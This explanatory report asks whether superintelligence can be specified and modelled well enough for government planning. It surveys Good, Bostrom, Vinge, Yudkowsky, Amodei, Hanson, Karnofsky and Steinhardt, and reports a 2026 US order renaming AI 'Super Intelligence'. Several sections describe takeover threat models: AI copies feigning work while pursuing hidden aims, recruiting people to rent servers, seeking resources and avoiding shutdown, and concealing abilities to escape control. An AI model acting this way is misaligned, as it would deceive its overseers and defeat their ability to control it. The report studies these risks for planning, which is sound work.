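# Can superintelligence be conceived concretely enough to plan for?

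## What superintelligence means and what a plan needs from the idea

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most people who use the word have a future artificial system in mind, and Tom's Guide noted in September 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated one (*Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The idea dates from the 1960s at the latest and has since moved from speculative papers into company strategies and draft laws. The people who plan for it disagree about when it might arrive and, more basically, about whether anyone can conceive of it clearly enough to guide a decision.

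Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, described the difficulty as emotional. In a remark usually credited to a 2017 NPR broadcast, he said that what especially worried him about AI was his own "inability to marshal the appropriate emotional response." An internet forum post, *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, starts from Harris's remark. The poster writes that Einstein is a concrete example of human genius, but that artificial superintelligence has no such example.

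The poster thinks the future can be fathomed. NASA's X-43, one of the fastest aircraft ever flown, reached 3.27 kilometres per second. Light in air travels some 90,000 times faster, at about 299,700 kilometres per second, so engineers cleverer than ours would have room to improve, though it is unclear how much of the gap any engineer could close. Software likewise contains flaws that nobody has found, and a better mind could find them. The poster wants an account that makes people feel the danger, but the usual candidates fail. Comparisons with financial markets or with Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, are too narrow, and listeners tend to laugh when told to extend the chess program's superiority to every human activity. Stories of a tyrant with surveillance drones are frightening, but a human stays in charge throughout. When a commenter offered the image of a dead planet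 stripped of every trace of its history, the poster replied that the image left out the superintelligence that had produced it.

That last reply suggests that the poster wants more than a frightening picture. A dead planet is easy to imagine, but the image includes no account of the thing that caused it or of how events would lead there.

### Two definitions and three forms

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The definition alone does not guarantee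 an explosion, because each round of improvement could be so much harder than the last that the process stalls.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest", and this definition is now in general use. Good's definition is stricter because his machine must beat the best human at everything, while Bostrom's "virtually" allows exceptions. Bostrom's definition also does not mention machines, so a biologically enhanced brain or a very well organised network of people would count if it performed well enough.

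Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by breadth, the range of tasks it covers, and margin, how far it surpasses humans at them. Stockfish far surpasses humans but only at chess, and a system slightly better than a competent professional at every task would lack the margin. Neither Good nor Bostrom quantified breadth or margin, and later writers mostly have not either. Business Today, for instance, places superintelligence above narrow AI, increasingly general AI and human-level AI on a ladder that it concedes is not a standard technical benchmark.

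Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence might take:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. If a doctorate takes 8,000 hours of work, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would finish one in about 48 minutes.
- A collective superintelligence is a very large number of minds working together, organised so that the whole far outperforms any group that exists today. A million copies of a good engineer could each take one part of a new aircraft, design it and check a neighbour's work. The gain is largest where a job splits into parts like this.
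- A quality superintelligence thinks better rather than faster. The usual illustration is the distance between chimpanzees and people: more time, or more chimpanzees, would not bring a troop any closer to calculus.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If he is right, the forms differ mainly in what each could do at first, which still matters a good deal to anyone preparing for that period.

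### Picturing, specifying and modelling

"Conceptualise" can mean picture, specify or model, and the complaint that nobody can conceptualise superintelligence tends not to distinguish between them. Picturing a thing means imagining it vividly, as the forum poster does with a lion sprinting across its enclosure towards the reader. Specifying it means stating conditions by which somebody could recognise an instance. Modelling it means knowing enough about how it works to predict the effects of its presence.

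Einstein is easy to picture, but a notion of superintelligence that concrete might satisfy the poster and still give a planner little help. Suppose someone in Bern in 1904 had known that a genius was working in the patent office. That knowledge would not have led them to expect special relativity the following year, and no test then in existence would have identified the right clerk.

By contrast, a city can write a sound building code for earthquakes even if none of its residents has ever felt one, because seismologists can specify an earthquake by its magnitude and engineers have a model of how shaking ground loads a building.

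A plan commits people to act when some event occurs and to prepare beforehand for its likely consequences. It needs the specification so that officials can tell whether the event has occurred. Otherwise they will not act, or will argue until acting is pointless. It also needs the model, because officials with no view of the consequences have no reason to buy one defence rather than another. Neither has to be complete. A specification can be vague about borderline cases and still settle the clear ones, and a model that correctly predicts two or three consequences is useful even if it misses the rest.

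The poster usefully compares vivid accounts of superintelligence to the odorant that suppliers add to natural gas, which has almost no smell. The odorant gets people who would never have read a gauge to leave the house, and vivid accounts might likewise alert people to a danger that most know only as an argument. But US pipeline rules require that a person with a normal sense of smell be able to detect the gas at one-fifth of the concentration at which it can ignite, so somebody had to know what the gas does, and at what concentration, before the smell could be of any use. Picturing a hazard gets people to attend to it once others have specified and modelled it. It can help a minister secure funding, but it can also make an event seem likelier than the evidence warrants, which is a reason to keep it out of the estimates.

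One commenter under the post doubted that the feeling was worth having. If the appropriate response to superintelligence is depression, the commenter preferred some intellectual distance. A planner could reasonably agree, as long as the distance did not stop her from working.

### A planner with three decisions

Suppose a minister in a national government asks an official to write a plan for superintelligence within the year. The official has read Good and Bostrom. She cannot wait for the experts to agree, and three decisions in her draft depend on what she thinks a superintelligence is.

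She must choose how much warning time to assume, meaning the time between the first sign clear enough to act on and the point when action no longer helps. If she assumes ten years, she can commission studies and amend the law in the ordinary way. If she assumes six months, the legal powers, staff and contracts must be in place beforehand, and the government pays for them even if nothing happens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, makes the case for short warning times. It argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession. If that century of progress took five years, a bill that needs two years to pass would span forty years of change at the old rate.

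She must also decide what to protect first. Her budget might cover only one large programme next year, and the candidates include the software that runs hospitals and the power grid, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the security of the data centres where the most capable models run, and the public's ability to know who is addressing it. The forum poster's example of undiscovered software flaws is a reason to start with the hospital and grid software. If the new system's main advantage were persuasion, patching software first would be a mistake.

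Finally, she must say which systems a rule covers. Suppose the plan requires developers of superintelligence to hold a licence. A company has to be able to tell, before it trains or releases a system, whether it needs the licence, and a regulator has to be able to check the answer. Bostrom's definition is too vague for this as it stands, since a court would have to settle how much is "greatly" and how many domains are "virtually all". Bills and petitions have already proposed several kinds of threshold.

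The line in the rule depends mostly on specification, and the choice of what to protect depends mostly on a model of what the system could do. Warning time depends on both, because she has to recognise the sign and then predict how long she has left.

### What the word came to mean in 2026

A planner in Washington has an additional problem with the title of her plan, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should make this change because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write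 "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, to the extent that the law allows. Older regulations and contracts keep the old words.

The order's definition, reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies "Super Intelligence" to the technologies and systems that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already covers under the name "artificial intelligence". That statute covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The definition does not require a system to outperform humans, and on a plain reading it includes a program that recommends films.

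In its order, the administration explained the change by describing the capabilities of "today's frontier systems" as going well beyond what people envisioned when they coined the older term, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. That may be a fair description of frontier systems, but it hardly justifies giving the same new name to every system the statute covers, many of which have barely changed in a decade.

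The order has had little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised its clients that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose statutory language for a new federal definition that could modify or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact such a definition, and the order leaves open whether the public will see the proposal. In late November Trump also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) pointed out that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a First Amendment challenge.

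Some companies followed the White House without waiting for a rule. Elon Musk said in early October that SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began to call data centres "superintelligence factories", The Indian Express reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’*. SpaceX now has a "Super Intelligence (SI) segment", which rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* put the segment's revenue at $7.6 billion. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also used the term on his October earnings call, but this is weak evidence that Meta was following the White House, because the company had described "personal superintelligence" by July 2025, as EconoTimes reported in *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026).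 Amazon and Alphabet continued to use "AI".

Reports conflict on whether Microsoft replaced "AI" with "SI" in its earnings release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026), relaying a social media post, says it did. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, reports that Microsoft kept "AI" in its results and used "SI" eight times in its letter to shareholders. The second account is more detailed and probably more reliable. The letter describes Microsoft as entering the SI era now. Yet *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from the company's AI division, Microsoft AI, uses "superintelligence" for a future system that would go far beyond human performance "across all conceivable activities".

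California's governor, Gavin Newsom, answered with an order requiring state agencies to say only "artificial intelligence", so federal and California officials now have instructions to call the same software by different names. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump has set up a group under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to write a report on risks and opportunities. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. A reader who finds "the risks of super intelligence" in a federal document can no longer tell whether the phrase refers to today's chatbots or to a system beyond any human. This report uses "superintelligence", as one word, in Bostrom's sense, and "Super Intelligence", as two capitalised words, only as the federal name for AI.

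Planners will hear four kinds of advice about superintelligence in that older sense. Some people hold that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, and that at best we can predict the results. Others picture it as millions of expert workers running many times faster than people, and consider what such a workforce could do. Those who want a definition that outsiders can check would define it as a level of performance, based on how far a system surpasses skilled humans and on how wide a range of tasks. Others think the idea misleads planners, who would do better to study existing systems and the institutions that use them.

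## The view that only the results of a smarter mind can be predicted

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict what follows the arrival of superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

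Vinge had run into the problem as a fiction writer. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence. The obvious sequel was about the first boosted human, but he never wrote it. In a note to a 1987 collection, he recalled that he once tried something similar and that the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can fake a quick mind by spending a week on a reply that the character makes in a second, but can't write down better thoughts than the author is able to have. By 1993, Vinge reported, more and more science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future."

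Vinge himself made predictions about superhuman minds. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. He predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be. This prediction was about what he called weak superhumanity, which is Bostrom's speed superintelligence. He found strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind, much harder to describe, and doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at a single human insight.

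Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated on an email list whether "posthumans" would be understandable at all. Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part. Yudkowsky later co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He eventually agreed with Vinge that a smarter mind's actions can't be predicted, but held that their results can be.

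### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky's standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and do at least as well as Deep Blue. You can't play that well, so you can't predict every move. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote most of the articles on AI, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play. IBM's programmers gave up the ability to foresee Deep Blue's moves when they built it to play better than they could, but they still knew that it would play to win.

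One reader of that article objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get the exact moves. This is true, given an absurd amount of time, but the person would only be running the program by hand. The principle concerns predictions that people make without running the program, and it concerns exact prediction of the whole sequence of moves. Good players can guess many of an engine's moves, such as obvious recaptures. But someone who guessed each move correctly 90% of the time would predict all of a 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time, if the guesses were independent.

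Yudkowsky calls being unsure of a smarter mind's actions but fairly sure of the result Vingean uncertainty. He uses a thought experiment to argue that this confidence doesn't come from partial knowledge of the moves. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves in each position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. Your prediction of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that you missed something, whereas you would consider the same move a blunder if RandomBlue made it.

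Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, makes the same point by asking what it means to call someone a better chess player. A weak player asked to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the best move he can find himself, and he would give the same answer for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only the odds he would give each of them of winning.

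The Elo rating system, which chess federations use to rank players, turns those odds into numbers. If one player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a 400-point advantage the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1/1.01, about 0.99. So as the gap grows from nothing to 800 points, a spectator goes from having no idea who will win to near certainty, and gets no better at naming the next move. There is a real pair of players about this far apart: TechSpot puts the chess program Stockfish at around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human player ever. The figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

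The argument also applies outside games. Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident enough of the destination to get into the car. To be that confident, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and can plan well enough to get him there. One commenter said that a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of prediction, since we know the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. This seems right, and it makes the argument more credible by making it more ordinary. It also shows how much the prediction depends on knowing the goal, which for the thermostat is the temperature setting.

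### Rich domains and efficient agents

How much a smarter mind can surprise us depends on the domain. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 possible positions, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a child who had learned to play it perfectly. In chess, nobody can compute the best strategy, but we know the legal moves and the three possible results. In geopolitics, we have no complete list of moves, we don't fully know the rules, and we have no agreed set of possible outcomes. A rich domain is one whose best strategies we cannot work out and whose possible outcomes we cannot bound. Geopolitics meets both conditions, while chess meets only the first. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also counts human psychology as rich, and asks how well people in the 10th century could have set an upper limit on the technology of the 20th.

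Even a very simple game can be part of a rich domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all of its options in our own minds. It doesn't need to be smarter than us, because even a fairly stupid program can do something nobody thought of by searching unusual possibilities.

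A stronger version of this view holds that we would not recognise the winning option even if someone showed it to us. An 11th-century householder who understood how to cool a room by running river water over a warm surface could study a sketch of an air conditioner and still see no reason why it should work, because the reason depends on physics that nobody knew then. This version should worry planners, who will presumably show a list of possible threats to a panel of experts, because the panel might strike out the one that would work.

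Yudkowsky also has a concept he calls efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. For beliefs, this means you can't predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could work that out, so could the superintelligence, and it would already have corrected its estimate.

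An efficient agent can be compared to the share price of a large, heavily traded company. The price is often wrong, as crashes show, but you should doubt anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves over the coming month from public information. An efficient agent deserves at least that much deference about everything in its domain. For plans, efficiency means that the agent's strategy does at least as well, by its own standards, as the best one you can think of. If you believe it will do X, and you can see that Y would get it more of what it wants, then either it won't do X or you have misjudged X or Y. Relative to an ordinary player, a modern chess program is already efficient in this sense.

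This is more useful to a regulator than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", because it can be tested by asking people to say in advance where the system will go wrong. If anyone can do so repeatedly, the system is not efficient relative to people in that domain. Companies easily fail this test. A firm's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had considered a bad choice for years. Yudkowsky therefore refuses to call corporations superintelligences.

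A commenter on the Arbital article replied that very little depends on whether a system is smarter than us in every way. A system that is smarter in some ways could be just as valuable or dangerous, so efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none. A reply conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker property would do. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests imagining an efficient agent as a time machine that always outputs whichever action leads to the best result by the agent's standard. It warns that this picture is a good guide to which policy the agent would choose but a poor guide to how much it could achieve.

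Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a smarter mind could achieve. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern stops after about six weeks and four million signals, then resumes every ten years. People work out that each burst is one frame of a moving picture, infer the physics of the universe it shows, and conclude that they are living in a simulation run by beings who think very slowly and are not especially bright. The humans pretend to be stupid, gain access to the beings' internet, and persuade someone there to mix some vials that arrive by post, which gives them working machinery outside the simulation. All of this takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the beings.

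Yudkowsky meant the story as an answer to people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agrees, but points out that a limit can be enormous, as with the power output of a supernova. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because at the Earth's surface Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by around one part in a billion. No webcam could register that difference, so the superintelligence could not determine from the frames which theory was true. The people in the story also get their results through ordinary, if gifted, human thinking over an immense amount of time. The story makes a good case that speed and numbers can produce something the other side never anticipates, but it hardly addresses what a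 better kind of mind would be like.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares based their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the distinction between predicting a result and predicting the route to it. Its introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Resources for Introduction*). *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by the blogger Quirk, quotes their example of buying a lottery ticket tomorrow. They cannot say how you will pick your numbers or which numbers will come up, but they can predict with great confidence that you won't win.

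*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the book's online supplement, applies this to the distant future. It calls predicting the details of a world with smarter-than-human AI "difficult, verging on impossible", but says it is easier to predict that somebody or something will eventually put most of the matter in the universe to use. It also mentions H. G. Wells, who described an atomic bomb in a 1914 novel. He got the details wrong, since his bomb burned for days instead of exploding at once, but he was right that people would build a weapon that used nuclear energy.

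Their main easy call is the claim in the book's title. *Book Review*, a long online summary, spells out the conditions: a superintelligence made with methods similar to today's, in a world similar to today's, would lead to the death of every human, whoever made it. The reviewer agrees after adding "probably". This is a much harder call than the lottery. We know a lottery's odds from its rules, and we know that Stockfish beats people because it has done so thousands of times. For superintelligence we have neither, only an argument, so we can be no more confident in the prediction than in the argument's least certain premise. Yudkowsky himself used to set a high bar for such predictions. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he wrote that some propositions about the future seemed forced to him, but that these should be relatively rare.

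*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes another complaint in its title, that forecasts of doom can't be falsified. A forecast that specifies only the final result gives critics very little to check along the way, but I would not call it unfalsifiable, since survival would refute it.

 But that evidence would come too late for anyone who has to plan now.

### What chess supplies and the world may not

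A forecaster can predict the result without predicting the moves only if the agent's goal is known, skill can decide the contest, and there is enough headroom between the best human performance and the best possible. Chess meets all three conditions. Its rules fix the goal, the two sides start with equal forces, and Stockfish's rating shows that the best humans played far below the highest possible level.

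How reliably the stronger chess player wins depends heavily on whether the two sides start with equal forces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated his own rating at about 1100, which gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million against a version of Stockfish rated 3549. He then played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to him. Without two bishops, it won about half. Without a rook, it beat him some 20 times in a row before he managed a draw, and he needed about 30 more games to win one. When he had the extra queen, he avoided gross blunders and traded pieces whenever he could, to leave Stockfish fewer opportunities for tricks.

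A superintelligence could likewise start far behind, with people in control of the electricity, the buildings and the armies. titotal admits that he doesn't know what the equivalent of a queen would be, and that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the cleverer side in the real world but don't exist in chess. One of his readers added that people can only use their advantage if they notice that there is a fight, and that hiding the fight also depends on intelligence. Stockfish also plays as if its opponent were as good as it is, and sets no traps specifically for weak players. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that the smarter side always wins, but does not show that people would win.

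Extra intelligence may hardly help with some problems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* gives the example of predicting the weather a year ahead, which requires such extremely precise measurements that even a far better mind couldn't do it. If a struggle for power resembles the weather, the smarter side would have an advantage across many struggles but could still lose any one of them.

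The goal is the most disputed of these requirements. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning of "real danger" to civilisation. Although Amodei takes the danger seriously, he distrusts predictions of AI behaviour from first principles. In a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that they rest on a hidden assumption that a model must have a single, coherent, narrow goal and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more complicated psychologically, with a wide range of humanlike motivations that they pick up from human writing during training. On this account, the result is harder to predict,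 just as a passenger can't be sure of reaching the airport if the driver also has errands to run and may feel like seeing a friend.

The best reply is that all this is true of current models, but the argument doesn't need a single goal. Someone who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, money, computing capacity and not being switched off are useful for nearly any ambitious aim, so a forecaster could expect a capable system to seek them whatever its aims. Yudkowsky and others call this instrumental convergence. Readers who defended it against Amodei added that if one developer builds a powerful system without these tendencies, another can build a more powerful one that has them.

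That reply shows that Amodei's evidence about the personality of present models does not settle how models that are much more capable would behave. But a reason to seek power can exist without being the strongest influence on what a system does, and another reader took this to be all that Amodei meant. The point about rival developers is a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and chess offers no evidence about that. Lawfare's review listed three questions that the book had not conclusively settled: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers intend, whether an AI with other aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The Deep Blue argument bears only on the second question.

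### The planner's three decisions

This view most helps the official drafting her government's plan decide where to draw the line. If nobody can list what a superintelligence might do, a rule that prohibits particular actions will miss the ones nobody thought of, so the rule should apply to the system itself. One possible line is efficiency, the point at which reviewers can no longer find predictable errors in a system's plans in a rich domain. Their approval of a plan is then weak evidence that it is safe, so she should want the licence in force before that point. But a company can test for efficiency only after training the system, which is too late if the licence has to come before training. The legal line will have to sit lower, at something that can be measured earlier. Instead of licensing such systems, Yudkowsky and Soares would stop everyone from building them.

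This view gives her reason to lean towards expecting little warning, but no estimate of how much she will get. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers responsible for it, and the humans in Yudkowsky's story concealed their abilities until concealment no longer mattered. She should therefore look for warning signs in systems that experts can still see through, and not count on a clear sign from a system that has surpassed them. An argument about chess can't establish whether that leaves her six months or ten years, because the answer depends on how quickly the second kind of system follows the first.

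This view helps her least in deciding what to protect first. You can know that Stockfish will beat you without knowing which of your pieces it will take. The argument from instrumental convergence gives her a slight reason to secure the data centres, because nearly any aim requires computing power, but no way to rank hospital software against the screening of DNA orders. To rank those, she needs some account of what a superintelligence could do in its first months, including how many copies of it would be running and how fast they would work.

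## The view that it can be pictured as millions of fast experts

Amodei asks planners to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of minds of a kind we already know, somewhat improved and sped up. Vinge noticed as a novelist that an author can fake a quick mind but not a better one, and Amodei's picture relies mostly on what an author can fake. The country has a population, a working speed and a location, so an official can think about it much as she would a foreign power.

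### The country of geniuses

Amodei wrote the definition behind the picture in 2024. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats it and gives "powerful AI" six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It could prove unsolved theorems or write an extremely good novel.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a keyboard and the internet. It can order materials and direct experiments.
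- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the outside world may slow them down.
- The copies can do unrelated jobs or collaborate as people do, and some groups of copies can have extra training for particular tasks.

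Most of this describes an outstanding remote employee. The employee becomes a country only because the company can copy it millions of times.

In January 2026 Amodei turned the definition into a thought experiment. A country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. They take ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world can take. Amodei asks what should worry the national security adviser of a major state, and thinks a competent official's report would probably call the country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century."

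He does not explain how he arrived at the figure of 50 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, covered the essay for Fortune a day after it appeared. The headline turned the supposition into a forecast that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

The adviser has five worries, which Amodei reaches largely by elimination. Her first is the country's own intentions if nobody controls it, because people that capable could divide up the work of a takeover and would have a fairly good chance of success. If the inhabitants do follow instructions, they are in effect mercenaries, and her second worry is that a terrorist could hire one. Few people who want to cause mass deaths are now able to, because those with the training, such as virologists with doctorates, usually have careers and a lot to lose. A genius for hire would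 give the ability to people who have only the motive. Her third worry is that one government or company might command the whole country and use it to seize power. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and obedient copies would remove that check.

The fourth worry is economic, and it remains even if the country only trades peacefully. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to factories, but a population that is good at nearly all cognitive work would also be good at the new jobs. Finally, the country's discoveries could compress a century of progress into a decade, and societies might not cope if longer lives, altered bodies or new kinds of dependence on machines arrived that quickly.

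Of the five worries, only takeover depends on what an AI would want. The other four arise even if every copy does exactly what its users ask, so an official can prepare for them without settling Amodei and Yudkowsky's disagreement about AI goals.

### Hanson, Karnofsky and Steinhardt

The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out a similar picture in far more detail. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that engineers can scan a human brain closely enough to run a working model of it on a computer, which Hanson calls an emulation, or em. An em has the original person's habits and style, and nobody can redesign it beyond a few tweaks because brains remain poorly understood. But an employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. A "kilo-em" runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it gains almost three years of experience in a day. Running costs rise roughly in proportion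 to speed, so a kilo-em costs about as much to run as a thousand ems working at human speed.

Hanson thinks copying ems (brain emulations) would matter more for economic growth than speeding them up, and he treats it as a myth that faster thinking alone would do much. Factories today can make machines quickly, but the supply of skilled workers grows slowly, so each additional machine adds less. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he argues that factories could produce ems as fast as the machines they operate. Without that limit, the world economy might double in a month, a week or even less, compared with about fifteen years recently.

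Hanson wrote the book partly to refute the claim that nobody can know the future. But he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, as Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. He assumes one new technology and then applies standard economics and physics, so a reader can reject one step and keep the others.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that even human-level AI could defeat humanity because so many copies of it could run at once. He supposes a system that can do more or less anything a person could do from a computer, but no better. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the two gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The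 developer could therefore use the same amount of computing power as training took to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find more efficient ways to run, allowing still more copies. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, call this a "population explosion".

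Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs turn on people together, and leaves aside why they might. He argues that the obvious defence, switching off the servers, might fail because the copies could recruit people to rent other servers for them, or could appear to be doing the company's work while pursuing their own aims. He asks readers whether they would feel safe if a vast population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

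Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, took his numbers from trends. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, projected a language model of 2030 and expected it to differ from human workers in five ways:

1. It would be superhuman at some tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics.
2. It would work at about five times human speed. Its developer could raise this to 125 times by accepting a fifth of the total output.
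3. The computing power used to train it would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.
4. Its copies would share what they learned, so that a million of them could gain 2,500 years of experience in a day.
5. It would train on data such as molecular structures and network traffic, of which people have little intuitive grasp.

Steinhardt adds that the 1.8 million years of work would take 2.4 months at five times human speed. That is true if the developer has enough machines to run 1.8 million copies at that speed. If the developer used only the machines that trained the model, the work would take as long as the training did, whatever the speed, because those machines can run fewer copies when each copy runs faster.

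### Counting the copies

Karnofsky and Steinhardt both rely on the fact that a developer still has its machines when training ends. Anyone can repeat their calculation with four inputs. Developers rarely publish the real figures for their leading models, so all four inputs here are assumptions:

- Training takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Training lasts 90 days.
- The model has 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to produce each token. A token is a word or a piece of one.
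- Each copy produces 10 tokens per second. This is slightly faster than the human thinking rate that Steinhardt uses, 380 words a minute, which comes to about 8.4 tokens per second.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the machines perform around 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP. The machines can therefore produce about 3.2 × 10^7 tokens per second, enough to run about 3.2 million copies at 10 tokens per second each.

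| Input changed tenfold | New value | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.2 million |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 32 million |
| Training time | 900 days | 320,000 |
| Active parameters | 10^11 | 32 million |
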